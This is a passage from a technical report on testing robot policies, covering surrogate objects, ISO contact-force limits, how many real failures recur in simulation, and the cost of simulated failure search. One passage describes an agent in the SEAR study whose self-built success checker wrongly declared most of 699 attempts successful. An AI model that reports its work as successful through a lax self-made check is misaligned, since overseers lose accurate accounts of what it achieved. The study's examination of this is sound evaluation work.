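To check whether a surrogate is valid, a team can compare how the policy approaches it with how the policy approaches the real object under safe conditions. For a knife, the team clamps the real knife to the table, keeps everyone out of reach, and sets the controller to stop the arm 10 centimeters away. The team then runs ten approaches to the real knife and ten to the replica, in random order and from matching starting positions.

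For each approach, the team records where the gripper crosses the stop line. Suppose the sideways position has a standard deviation of 10 millimeters with either knife, and the two averages differ by 4 millimeters. The 95% interval for the true difference is

4 ± 2.10 × 10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 4 ± 9.4 mm

or about −5 to 13 millimeters. If the team decided beforehand that a shift of up to 15 millimeters wouldn't affect the failure, the replica passes. With only five approaches to each knife, the interval would run from −11 to 19 millimeters, and the check would be inconclusive.

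The team should compare height, speed and gripper angle in the same way, and also look at each path separately. If the policy heads for the handle in half of its approaches to the real knife and for the blade in the other half, the average path ends at a point between them that the gripper never reaches.

Ten more approaches with no knife on the table show whether the policy reacts to knives at all. If the robot takes the same path with the real knife, the replica and no knife, the replica's appearance probably doesn't matter, because the policy ignores the knife.

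A person's hand can't be within reach of a moving arm, even to check whether the policy reacts to a dummy hand as it does to a real one. Instead, the team can park the arm at several points along a recorded approach and cut power to its motors. At each point, a volunteer places a hand in the scene, and the policy calculates its next movement without carrying it out. The team then repeats the calculation with a dummy hand in the same place. This is safe, but it compares the policy's reactions at only a few points, so it can miss small differences that add up over a whole approach.

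Neither version tests what happens after contact. To test that, the team has to weigh both objects and measure their friction, for example by dragging each across the gripper's rubber pad with a spring scale. The friction coefficient is the pulling force divided by the object's weight.

### What the contact standards cover

When the hazard is a robot striking or trapping a person, existing safety standards provide measuring methods and limits. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the current edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot installations. It incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work close to people. The standard's annexes on contact limits and validation are guidance rather than binding requirements.

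ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for 29 body locations, based on the onset of pain, not injury. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, the specification gives force values for blunt contact and pressure values for semi-sharp contact. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* traces some of the limits to a study of 100 people and explains that the pressure limits apply only when a semi-sharp robot part clamps the body.

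Engineers measure contact by replacing the body part with a force sensor on a spring. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, specifies a spring stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter for the hand, 25 for the chest and 10 for the abdomen. The device stays fixed and takes at least 1,000 readings a second. Contact that exceeds either the force or the pressure limit counts as a failure.

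A fixed device exaggerates the force of a bump, because a free hand would move away. If a gripper with an effective mass of m hits a spring of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is

peak force = v × √(k × m)

A 2-kilogram mass moving at 0.25 meters per second against the hand's spring produces a force of 97 newtons. If the hand is free to move and has a mass of 0.6 kilograms, the effective mass falls to (2 × 0.6) ÷ (2 + 0.6) = 0.46 kilograms and the force to 47 newtons. IFA, DGUV's research institute, publishes a table that corrects impact readings for the device's stiffness. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), a specification for such measurements, covers both movable devices and fixed ones whose readings are converted. A fixed device represents a hand trapped against a table much better, because the trapped hand can't move away.

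ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) is a draft report with simpler limits for contact below the neck. ISO sent it back to the committee instead of publishing it, so its numbers may change.

| Type of contact | Limits for any number of contacts | Limits for at most one contact per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bump | 44 N and 56 N/cm² | 120 N and 150 N/cm² |
| Trapped body part | 22 N and 28 N/cm² | 43 N and 54 N/cm² |

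These documents leave out many hazards that a failure search might find. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover household robots or loads such as acids or molten metal, and the draft excludes sharp edges, hot surfaces and falls after the first contact. A force limit alone also does little to make a knife safe. Pressing 2 centimeters of an edge 0.02 millimeters wide against skin with 5 newtons produces a pressure of 1,250 newtons per square centimeter, more than 40 times the draft's lowest limit. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at an introduction to ISO/TS 15066 whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is acceptable at all.

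### A worked example: the hand beside the block

Suppose a search predicts that a policy told to pick up a red block will press its gripper onto a hand lying next to the block. No single surrogate both looks like a hand and measures force properly, so the team tests the behavior and the force separately.

To test the behavior, the team uses a silicone hand in a sleeve, with a touch sensor under the surface. The hand has already passed the check with the motors off. Any touch counts as a failed trial. The team will consider the failure confirmed if at least three of 20 trials end in a touch, because the 95% interval for three in 20 starts at 5%, a higher touch rate than the team would accept near people.

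Each trial stops when the sensor reads 10 newtons or after 15 seconds. The series ends after 20 trials, or immediately if the arm leaves its permitted area or fails to stop. Nobody stands within reach, so the arm can move at its normal speed.

The gripper touches the silicone hand in 14 of the 20 trials. In 20 more trials with no hand on the table, it passes through the same space 15 times. The policy apparently doesn't react to the hand.

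To measure the force, the team bolts the spring-loaded device where the hand was and replays the motor commands from five of those 15 trials. The policy isn't running, so the device doesn't need to look like a hand. The team also switches off the 10-newton stop, because DGUV allows a measurement to rely only on limits that qualify as safety functions. In the worst replay, the force peaks at 40 newtons on impact, then settles at 35 newtons while the device is under the gripper. The contact area is 2 square centimeters.

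The peak is below the draft's 44-newton limit for bumps, and both pressures are well within their limits. But the steady 35 newtons exceeds the 22-newton limit for a body part that the robot may trap repeatedly. At a touch rate of 70%, someone who rests a hand there twice a day would be under the gripper 1.4 times a day on average, so the 22-newton limit applies. If retraining reduced the contacts to one a month, the 43-newton limit would apply instead, and 35 newtons would meet it.

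Robotiq, a gripper manufacturer, quotes 140 newtons as the maximum contact force in ISO/TS 15066 but doesn't say which body part this applies to, so a team should take the value for the hand from the standard itself before the first trial.

The test confirms that the policy reaches through a hand-shaped object in this scene, with a touch rate between 48% and 85%, and that the arm can press harder than the draft allows for repeated contact. It doesn't measure how often people put their hands there or whether they would pull away in time. The policy might also react differently to a moving or gloved hand. Because the replay repeats fixed commands, it can't show whether the policy would lift the gripper after detecting resistance.

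Passing the force test would not have made the behavior acceptable either, because the same reach with a screwdriver in the gripper could seriously injure someone. Retraining the policy means repeating both tests. DGUV recommends new force measurements after a program change, and new weights can change the arm's path and speed as much as a program change can.

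## Which real failures can simulation reproduce, and which can its search never find?

Simulation can reproduce many failures that come from a policy's decisions, because the same policy can make the same mistake in a simulated copy of the scene. It can't reproduce a failure whose cause nobody built into the simulator, such as a worn gripper pad, so searching the simulator can't find it either. In the one set of matched robot-arm trials that allows a count, about three fifths of the real failures also occurred in simulation.

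### From a robot's log to a simulated failure

To measure this share, a team collects failures from the real robot, rebuilds each one in the simulator and counts how many happen again. The team starts with the robot's log, which should contain timestamped camera images, joint positions and motor commands. A program estimates each object's starting position from the first images. Mass and friction aren't visible in images, so the team measures them on the real objects or adjusts them until the simulated motion matches the recording.

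*Recova* (2026), a system that teaches robots to recover from failures, uses a coding agent for this job. The agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs. It builds a copy of the workstation in MuJoCo and replays a recorded movement there, then adjusts the objects' positions and contact properties until the replay matches the real camera views.

A good fit can still leave important properties unknown. If the robot shoves a box and the box slides to a stop, it travels

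distance = v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

where v is its speed when the gripper lets go and μ is its friction with the table. The mass cancels out, so a 100-gram box and a 1-kilogram box fit the video equally well, but a gripper that can lift the light one may drop the heavy one. Tuning the properties on the failure itself is also risky, because with enough adjustment a team can make almost any failure reappear. It is safer to fit them on the part of the log before the failure.

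The team then runs the rebuilt scene in two ways. An action replay sends the recorded motor commands to the simulated arm, without the policy, to test whether the same movements lead to the same failure in the simulated physics. A closed-loop run puts the policy back in control, with simulated images as its input, to test whether it makes the mistake in simulation, since a search can't find the mistake otherwise.

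| Action replay | Closed-loop run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | the simulator contains the cause, so a search could find the failure |
| fails | succeeds | the physics is adequate, but the policy moves differently, perhaps because the images differ |
| succeeds | fails | the physics lacks the cause, and the policy fails for some other reason |
| succeeds | succeeds | the cause is missing, or an object is slightly out of place |

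Both tests need to be repeated with the objects shifted by as much as the possible error in their estimated positions. The closed-loop failure rate also needs a baseline, since the policy will sometimes fail in ordinary simulated scenes too.

### Rebuilding failures from boxes and drawers

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) makes action replay part of the robot's response to failure. The robot plans with a skill effect model, a network that predicts how a skill such as pushing or picking and placing will change the relations between objects, for example whether a cup is on a table. If the relations after a skill differ from the prediction, the robot stores what it saw, the skill it used, and the relations before and after.

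It then rebuilds the scene in Isaac Gym and runs the same skill there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator has reproduced the failure and the robot's prediction was at fault. If the results differ, the method attributes the failure to a gap between simulation and reality and does not try to learn from that failure.

The reconstruction crudely represents each object as a standard shape, such as a box, an open box or a drawer, with preset friction. That was enough because the failures were mostly errors of reasoning. In one, the robot didn't account for capsules moving with the cups that held them. A box-shaped cup carries its contents as a real one does, but it would be a poor model of a cup slipping out of a gripper.

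One failure is too little to retrain a network, so the method turns it into 20 varied scenes. It starts with M random scenes and repeatedly moves the objects in each scene i, whose positions are sᵢ:

change in sᵢ = (η ÷ M) × Σⱼ [k(sⱼ, sᵢ) × ∇ log P(sⱼ) + ∇k(sⱼ, sᵢ)]

Here P(sⱼ) is the model's probability that scene j has the same relations as the real scene before the failure, k measures how similar two scenes are, η is the step size, and each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the positions in scene j. The first term moves the scenes toward the relations that preceded the failure, and the second keeps the scenes different from one another. The method then chooses actions whose results the model predicts with the least certainty.

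Retraining on these 20 scenes raised simulated success at organizing a table from 11% to 86%, over 300 trials. Adding 2,000 ordinary examples instead raised it only to 16%. After retraining, the real robot succeeded around 80% of the time, with ten trials for each number of objects.

These are good results for repairing a policy, but they don't include the share of real failures that recurred in simulation. Huang and colleagues report that the robot traced its failures to wrong predictions as long as the 3D camera data was clean, but they don't say how many failures they replayed. When they added noise to the data, the real and rebuilt scenes disagreed more and success fell. A match in relations also doesn't prove that the same thing went wrong, because a cup that slipped from the gripper and a cup that the arm knocked over can both end up "not on the shelf".

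### Four track runs, simulated again

The driving study shows how far apart a real run and its reconstruction can be even when the timing comes from the log. Only four of the 23 track runs had accurate enough position logs for Fremont and colleagues to compare. The gap of 5 to 11 units mentioned earlier is a distance in the Skorokhod metric. If x(t) is the real car's position at time t and y(t) the simulated car's, the distance is

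D(x, y) = minimum over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| )

The function r is a retiming, which may speed up or slow down the simulated run but can't change the order of events. Each retiming gets a score, which is the larger of its biggest time shift in seconds and the biggest remaining separation in meters. The distance is the lowest score that any retiming can achieve, so an otherwise identical path that strays by one meter at a single point has a distance of 1.

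Because one bad moment determines this value, the team also used dynamic time warping, which averages the disagreement over the whole path.

| Track run | Worst gap, real to simulated | Worst gap between simulations | Average gap, real to simulated | Average gap between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, run 1 (the collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 (safe) | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
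| S1, run 2 (safe) | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |

The study has no test case S3, so the last label must be a misprint. On average, the paths were only about one unit apart, but the run that ended in a collision had the largest gap by both measures. Part of the difference arose because the driving software would not start from the real starting position, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't capture the effect of a slight uphill slope.

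Because the gap between simulation and reality reached 5 meters, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 meters from the pedestrian to guarantee that the real car stayed 2.5 meters away, even with perfect timing. In all seven simulated test cases, the simulated car came within 6 meters.

The paper reports how far apart the paths were, but not how often the resimulated car hit the pedestrian, which is needed to calculate a recurrence rate. The team found the causes of the unsafe runs by playing back the recorded data in a viewer that shows what the software detected, predicted and planned, without resimulating the runs. A complete log can be more useful than a reconstruction for diagnosing failures.

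### Better policies, fewer reproduced failures

Hickok's matched episodes provide the count that the other studies lack, although they were closed-loop runs in prepared layouts rather than reconstructions from logs. Of the 146 real failures, 57 happened in layouts where simulation had predicted success, so 61% recurred in simulation. The share varied widely between systems:

| System | Real failures | Also failed in simulation |
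|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 34 | 17 (50%) |
| π0.5 | 37 | 22 (59%) |
| MolmoAct2 | 38 | 34 (89%) |

The worse a system performed on the real arm, the larger the share of its real failures that also occurred in simulation, partly because a weak policy's real and simulated failures often coincide by chance. For the three best systems, the simulator missed at least half of the real failures.

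Simulation may do better at finding regions where failures are common. *TwinRL* (2026), which uses a simulated copy of a robot's workspace to guide training on the real robot, compared success rates in simulation and on the real robot from matched starting positions, using a task where the robot inserts a hexagonal block. The success rates could differ, but the regions that were easier in simulation were also easier on the real robot. The comparison covers only one task, and the team had trained the policy partly on data from the simulated copy, which probably improved the agreement.

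### Four reasons a search finds nothing

| Why the search misses the failure | Examples | What would bring it within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator lacks the cause | wear, heat, loose cables, network delay, calibration drift | modeling the fault and letting the search vary it |
| The simulated physics is too simple | cloth, liquids, soft food | a better model of the material |
| The search never varies the condition | unusual starting positions, clutter left by earlier attempts | a wider search |
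| The success checker overlooks the failure | a squashed banana that counts as delivered | a stricter checker |

Searching in simulation cannot find failures whose causes the simulator leaves out. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models write and improve control programs for a real two-armed robot, with up to 12 hours of practice per task. The practice wore through some of the gripper's pads. In most simulators, a pad has the same friction after 10,000 grasps as on the first. Hickok cites similar problems in other laboratories, including joint motors whose zero positions differ between arms of the same design, a misaligned camera and test objects that wore down. Huang and colleagues add cables and belts that stretch over time.

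Tests of language-model agents commonly pause the simulator while the model computes, which removes the delay from the simulation. Hickok notes that his own tests do this. The pause does no harm if the cup is standing still. But if a conveyor belt carries the cup at 0.2 meters per second, a real delay of 0.3 seconds puts it 6 centimeters from where the policy last saw it.

Once someone has modeled a fault, a search can find the failures it causes. The LIBERO-RIG benchmark adds hardware faults to LIBERO's simulated household tasks. Wang and colleagues used it to test programs that Claude Opus 5 had developed on a fault-free simulated robot.

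| Simulated hardware, moderate fault | Success |
|---|---|
| No fault | 96% |
| Worn gripper pads | 94% |
| Arm mounted slightly out of place | 92% |
| Noisy joint readings | 74% |
| Scene camera moved | 9% |

The programs convert pixels into positions using an assumed camera location and never check it. A search would find this weakness almost immediately if it could move the camera, but would report a nearly perfect policy if the camera were fixed. Moving the camera affected VLAs less, lowering average success across eight models from 93% to 45%.

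The small effect of simulated pad wear may not hold on the real robot, because the wear model is simplified and nobody has compared it with the pads that wore through there. LIBERO-RIG can also change how often the controller sends commands, but Wang and colleagues had to leave out that fault because their setup always ran at the normal rate.

*EAST* (2026) injects faults at several points while two policies attempt six RoboTwin tasks. It leaves hardware tests to future work and cautions that contact forces, sensing, controller timing and the consequences of a failure can differ on a physical robot. Fault injection can show what would happen if a camera slipped, but a team needs maintenance records to know how often cameras slip.

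Simplified physics can hide failures from a search. One photograph in *SEAR* shows a gripper squeezing a real banana. All simulated objects in Hickok's test bed are rigid, so a banana there keeps its shape whether the grip is gentle or crushing, and nothing would lead even a long search to return the crushing grip.

A simulation can also miss a failure because its arm moves more accurately than the real one. Opus 5's block-stacking program treated the real arm's normal position error of about 3 millimeters as contact with the tower, so it released cubes too high. Cubes that fell had typically been released 6.5 millimeters above the correct height. A simulated arm that followed its commands exactly would not have triggered this mistake.

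**Conditions outside the search**
In *SEAR*, the programs reset the scene themselves between practice attempts and rarely created difficult starting positions. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block onto its outline, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes that a person set up.

Six practice runs each ended with ten successes in a row. If those ten attempts had been a random sample of the test scenes, a true success rate below 74% would have been unlikely. But only one of the six programs succeeded in all ten test scenes, and two scored 40%. The practice took place on a real robot, so the simulator did not cause these failures. A simulated search could easily have included the larger turns, but only if someone had thought to allow them.

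A search that resets the simulated scene before every rollout will also never find failures caused by earlier attempts. While practicing to spell SEAR with letter blocks, Opus 5's programs knocked an S, an E and an R off the table over several hours. The agent noted that the letters were missing but kept trying, and it finished with one success in 45 scored attempts.

A simulation search misses failures that its success checker counts as successes. Written checkers sometimes accept unfinished tasks, and a checker that an agent builds for itself can be far worse. In one simulated run in *SEAR*, an agent without an outside judge based its checker on 16 attempts. Only three of them failed, all without any movement, so they were a poor guide to other ways of failing. The checker later declared 699 successes and was wrong about 91% of them. A failure search using this checker would have missed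 more than 600 failures.

### How common are the unreachable causes?

The best evidence would be counts of failure causes from robots in everyday use, but these are hard to find. The closest substitute is Wang and colleagues' audit of 116 failed or partly failed results in *SEAR*. In 87 of them, the robot stopped because of a limit, rule or movement that the language model had chosen itself. For example, one program limited the arm's reach to 0.49 meters, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended it to 0.56 meters. In most of the other cases, the robot's safety and planning software blocked a movement. Wang and colleagues traced only two failures to an arm's unfinished calibration.

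A simulator could reproduce most of these failures, because a reach limit in a program applies in any scene where an object is beyond it. This is encouraging for search, but it may not hold for VLAs, which have no written limits to check. The 116 results also mix whole attempts with single block placements, and the tests lasted only a few days in a laboratory, so cables and motors had little time to wear out.

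*CoEnv* (2026), a system that plans movements for several arms in a simulated copy of the real scene, illustrates four failures on real robots. A stacked cube slid off because its real position differed slightly from the simulated one, two arms missed a handover, a gripper held a pot lid at an unstable point, and a planning error made the robot drop a brush. The planning error could have shown up in simulation, but the position mismatch could not have if the simulated positions were assumed to be correct. Four selected examples can't show how common each kind of failure is.

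### What a clean search proves

The miss rate, m, is the share of real failures that don't recur in simulation. With it, a team can turn a clean simulated record into a statement about the real robot. If r is the real failure rate and s the simulated one over the same range of scenes, the simulated failures must include at least the real ones that recur:

s ≥ (1 − m) × r, so r ≤ s ÷ (1 − m)

Suppose a policy completes 3,000 randomly chosen simulated rollouts without a failure, which puts s below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The limit on r then depends on the miss rate:

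| Miss rate | Highest plausible real failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 39% (Hickok's five systems together) | 0.16% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |

The rollouts have to be a random sample of the scenes the robot will meet. A search that finds no failures gives no value for s, because it doesn't choose scenes in proportion to how often they occur.

The bigger problem is that a miss rate measured on one version of a policy doesn't apply to the next. Once a team fixes every failure that its simulator shows, only the failures that the simulator misses remain, so the repaired policy's miss rate approaches 100%. The limit on r then becomes useless, even though the policy's record in simulation is at its best.

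It makes more sense to estimate what will be left before making the repairs:

real failure rate after repair ≈ m × r

Hickok's language-model agent failed in 36% of its real episodes, and 62% of those failures did not appear in simulation. Fixing every failure that did appear would leave a real failure rate of about 22%, and more simulated rollouts would not lower it. This is an estimate, because a repair can fix failures that did not appear in simulation or introduce new ones.

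Only hardware trials in scenes that went well in simulation can give a reliable upper limit on how often the robot fails in such scenes. In the driving study, 1 of 15 such trials was unsafe, so the 95% interval for the real rate is 1% to 30%. More simulated runs would not narrow that interval, but about 300 hardware trials without a failure would lower the upper limit to 1%.

Measuring the miss rate itself takes fewer trials but gives a rough answer. If a team rebuilds 20 real failures in simulation and 15 recur, the miss rate is 25%, with an interval from 11% to 47%. The 20 should be a random sample of the robot's failures in normal use. Even a random sample can't include a failure that is too rare to have happened yet.

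## How much should simulated search be discounted?

The discount for a simulated failure that nobody has tested on the robot is the chance that it won't recur there. If 60% of comparable failures recur, the discount is 40%. The few published rates vary so much with the policy, task and simulator that a team has to measure its own. Even after a heavy discount, simulated search can find more failures per hour of robot time than testing ordinary scenes.

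### What a search campaign is worth

The raw number of simulated failures is a poor measure of a search, because it includes artifacts and repeats. A better one is

distinct confirmed failures = candidates found × share that pass the screen × reproduction rate ÷ confirmed candidates per failure mode

Dividing this by the total cost gives the yield. Failures also differ in how much they matter, so the value of a campaign is

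value = Σ (yearly encounters with the condition × real failure rate × harm per failure) − simulation cost − hardware cost

with the sum taken over the distinct confirmed failures. This assumes that the team can repair each failure completely and at no extra cost.

Suppose a search returns 400 failures. With the rates from the earlier screening example, 152 of them (38%) pass the screen. They fall into 19 modes of eight failures each, and the team tests one representative of each mode. If 63% of the representatives recur, the team confirms 12 distinct failures.

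Ten trials of each candidate and 40 of an ordinary scene make 230 trials, which cost about $1,900 at five minutes per trial and $100 an hour for the robot and its operator. Running 10,000 simulated rollouts at the speed of the video model built by Jeon and colleagues takes about 240 hours on one graphics processor, or about $700 at $3 an hour. If the robot meets each condition 50 times a year, fails half the time and does $20 of damage per failure, each repair saves $500 a year. With 12 repairs, the campaign is then worth 12 × $500 − $700 − $1,900 = $3,400 in its first year. It would lose money that year if the reproduction rate were below 27%.

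The robot time each trial takes matters a great deal, but papers rarely report it, as Li and colleagues point out. One exception they cite is AutoEval, a system that resets scenes and scores attempts automatically. It ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours, or one every 1.7 minutes, with three human interventions. As real trials get faster, simulated search has less of an advantage over running the robot more.

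### Four person-hours or 33 per unsafe run

The track tests by Fremont and colleagues allow a rough comparison between search and unselected testing. Eight people working for a full day is 64 person-hours. With 25 runs in the day, each run costs 2.6 person-hours. The cost of finding one unsafe run is

cost per unsafe run = cost per run ÷ share of runs that are unsafe

In the cases that simulation had marked as unsafe, 62.5% of track runs were unsafe, so each unsafe run costs about 4 person-hours. For unselected cases, the share has to be estimated. About 2% of all simulated cases were unsafe. If those fail on the track 62.5% of the time and all the others fail 6.7% of the time, a randomly chosen case is unsafe in

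0.02 × 62.5% + 0.98 × 6.7% = 7.8%

of runs, at about 33 person-hours each. Search makes unsafe runs about eight times cheaper to find.

These rates come from only 8 and 15 runs, so the table repeats the calculation with the ends of their 95% intervals.

| Rates used | Unsafe runs, selected cases | Person-hours each | Unsafe runs, random cases | Person-hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as measured | 62.5% | 4.1 | 7.8% | 33 |
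| low end for selected cases | 31% | 8.4 | 7.1% | 36 |
| low end for selected cases, high end for the rest | 31% | 8.4 | 30% | 8.6 |

The last row combines two unlikely errors, but it shows that these data alone can't exclude the possibility that search saved almost nothing.

Some of the assumptions make search look worse than it was. The 6.7% comes mostly from cases close to the failures, so it is probably too high for random cases. Random cases would also need new dummy settings before nearly every run. Other assumptions matter less to the comparison because they affect both sides equally. At 10 to 15 minutes per run, 25 runs take between four and six hours, so the day may have required up to 82 person-hours. It required fewer if some of the eight people left after the setup.

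The team itself spent about 10 person-hours per unsafe run, because 15 of its 23 runs tested cases that were safe in simulation. Those 15 runs are the only baseline for the 62.5% figure.

Three further costs make search less attractive than the factor of eight suggests.

The first is the work of building the simulator. Fremont and colleagues drove around the site collecting hundreds of gigabytes of sensor data, then used the data to build a 3D model textured with tens of thousands of photographs. They don't report how many hours this took. If it took 500 person-hours, saving 29 person-hours per unsafe run would recover that time after about 17 unsafe runs.

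Setup takes half a day and 32 person-hours whichever cases the team runs, and each run after that takes 1.3 person-hours. A team that needs only one unsafe run can therefore expect to spend 34 person-hours with selected cases and 48 with random ones. This difference is proportionally much smaller than the difference in the number of runs.

Repeated faults also reduce the yield. Twenty-five runs of the two selected cases would produce about 16 unsafe runs, but far fewer than 16 different faults. The five unsafe runs in the actual tests had three suspected causes, and the unsafe run outside the selected cases had one of the same three.

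### Failures that ordinary testing finds anyway

Counting all failures equally undervalues ordinary testing, which finds problems in proportion to how often users will meet them. A fault that ruins 5% of normal attempts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 random trials. A fault that ruins one attempt in 5,000 would need about 15,000 trials for the same chance, and no team will run that many on a robot. Simulated search is most useful for finding faults this rare, provided they are serious enough to matter.

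Random scenes are also a weak baseline, because a team can search on the robot itself. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses at most 100 real trials. After each result, a statistical model helps choose the next camera viewpoint, table height or object position to test. This kind of search can't return a simulator artifact, but running thousands of trials is impractical, so it suits a few conditions that a person can change by hand. The fairest test of simulated search would compare it with search on the robot, giving both the same robot hours, but no published study of manipulation appears to have done this.

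### Estimating the real success rate instead

Simulation can also help to estimate how well a policy performs on average, and here a team can correct the simulator's bias instead of discounting each failure. In SureSim, a method from 2025, Badithela and colleagues run a policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a small random sample of them on hardware. The estimate is

real average ≈ simulated average + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

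If a policy scores 72% in simulation and does 5 points better on hardware in the paired scenes, the estimate is 77%.

The gain in precision depends on how well the paired scores agree. Let Y be the real score in a scene, S the simulated score, σ_Y and σ_S their standard deviations, and ρ their correlation. With unlimited simulation, only the correction has sampling error. A more general version of the method multiplies the simulated scores by a factor β, and the variance that remains in each pair is

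Var(Y − βS) = σ_Y² − 2βρσ_Yσ_S + β²σ_S²

This is smallest when β = ρσ_Y ÷ σ_S. Substituting that value gives

smallest variance = σ_Y² × (1 − ρ²)

Without simulation, the variance would be σ_Y², so with simulation the team needs only 1 − ρ² times as many hardware trials for the same precision. A correlation ρ of 0.5 saves 25% of the trials, 0.7 saves about half, and 0.9 saves 81%. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also derives the factor for a limited number of simulations, which is 1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n) for n pairs and k additional simulated scenes.

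SureSim fixes β at 1, which can make the estimate worse. Setting Var(Y − S) below σ_Y² shows that simulation helps only if

ρ > σ_S ÷ (2σ_Y)

If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added as many as 2,100 other simulated objects. One policy had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could do the same with other objects. The other policy was π0, trained further to put seven kinds of object in a box. Scores included partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp. Each experiment used 60 pairs.

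| | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real − simulated | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The savings are smaller than the formula allows. For the tomato policy, the variance fell by almost half, but the team saved only a little over a quarter of the trials. Most of the shortfall is probably because SureSim's confidence intervals are valid even for small samples and have to account for a wider range of values once simulated scores are included.

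Simulation didn't help in the last row, which differs from the row above only in leaving out the hardest starting position. π0 almost always succeeded from the remaining three, so the real scores hardly varied and there was almost nothing for the simulator to predict. Subtracting the simulated scores only added noise, which doubled the variance. A simulator that helps estimate the success of a mediocre policy can therefore be useless for a good one.

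The driving tests in *Sim2Val* show how large the gain can be. They used 138 real intersection scenes with simulated copies, plus 781 simulated scenes without a real counterpart. For the car's closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and the variance fell by 83%. Matching that precision with real tests alone would have taken 807 scenes. But for a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. Training a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because the training used 50 of the 200 pairs.

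Badithela and colleagues warn that the intervals in *Sim2Val* can be too narrow in small samples because they rely on an estimated variance. They also tested such intervals by running one simulator with two lighting settings and treating one as the real world. The true average fell outside the intervals more often as the number of simulated scenes grew.

Neither method works on failures found by search, because both need scenes drawn at random from the conditions the estimate is meant to cover. Luo and colleagues suggest correcting for selection by weighting each scene, which requires knowing how likely the procedure was to choose it. Weighting can't correct for a search that keeps only the worst-scoring scenes, because most scenes then have no chance of being chosen.

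Preparing a simulator for estimation can even make it worse for search. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy succeeded as often as possible. This doesn't harm the estimate when real trials correct the average afterward, but it could remove real failures from the simulation that a search should have found.

### Why last year's discount may be wrong today

Retraining a policy changes the discount even if the simulator stays the same. Let r be the policy's real failure rate, c the share of real failures that the simulator also shows, and f the share of real successes that it wrongly shows as failures. The reproduction rate is then

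r × c ÷ [r × c + (1 − r) × f]

Suppose the simulator predicts 60% of the failures that occur on the robot (c) and wrongly predicts failure in 10% of the cases where the robot succeeds (f). If the policy fails 40% of the time on the robot, 80% of its simulated failures recur there. If retraining cuts the real failure rate to 5%, only 24% recur. The discount rises from 20% to 76% even though the simulator hasn't changed. In practice c would probably fall as well, because the failures that remain after retraining tend to be those the simulator misses.

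The discount also depends on the task. Hickok had to shrink many of the larger objects to 70–90% of their real size in simulation, which affects a task with a large object more than one with a die. The difference between simulated and real success was largest in the bin tasks for GR00T N1.7, and in the bin and moving tasks for π0.5. A rate measured on one of these policies or tasks would have been wrong for another, even with the same arm and scanned room.

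Changing the reconstruction can also change the discount. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of two simulated copies of a two-armed robot's workspace. Scores were wrong by 17.5 points on average in a copy made with a default recipe and by 7.0 in a carefully built one. The correlation with real scores was 0.51 for the default copy and 0.90 for the careful one, though ten combinations of task and policy are too few to be sure that the correlations differ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that separating two correlations takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials. Few teams could detect such a change from their own data, so it is safer to assume that a new policy or reconstruction needs a new discount.

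### Updating the discount as trials arrive

A team can start with a rough guess, again in the form of a Beta distribution, and correct it after every tested candidate:

expected reproduction rate = (a + recurrences) ÷ (a + b + candidates tested)

Here a and b describe the belief before testing. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) applies the same method to robot success rates with a = b = 1, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

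A team can add results from an earlier project to a and b at reduced weight. Suppose 12 of 20 candidates recurred for last year's policy. Counting each result at a quarter weight adds 3 to a and 2 to b. The team then tests eight candidates from this year's search, and two recur.

| Weight of last year's result | Expected rate before testing | After 2 of 8 recur |
|---|---|---|
| full | 59% | 50% |
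| one quarter | 57% | 40% |
| none | 50% | 30% |

The weight of a quarter is a judgment. A small change to the policy justifies a higher weight, and a new simulator justifies one near zero. The candidates tested should be a random sample of those that passed the screen, because testing the most convincing ones first would make the discount look too small.

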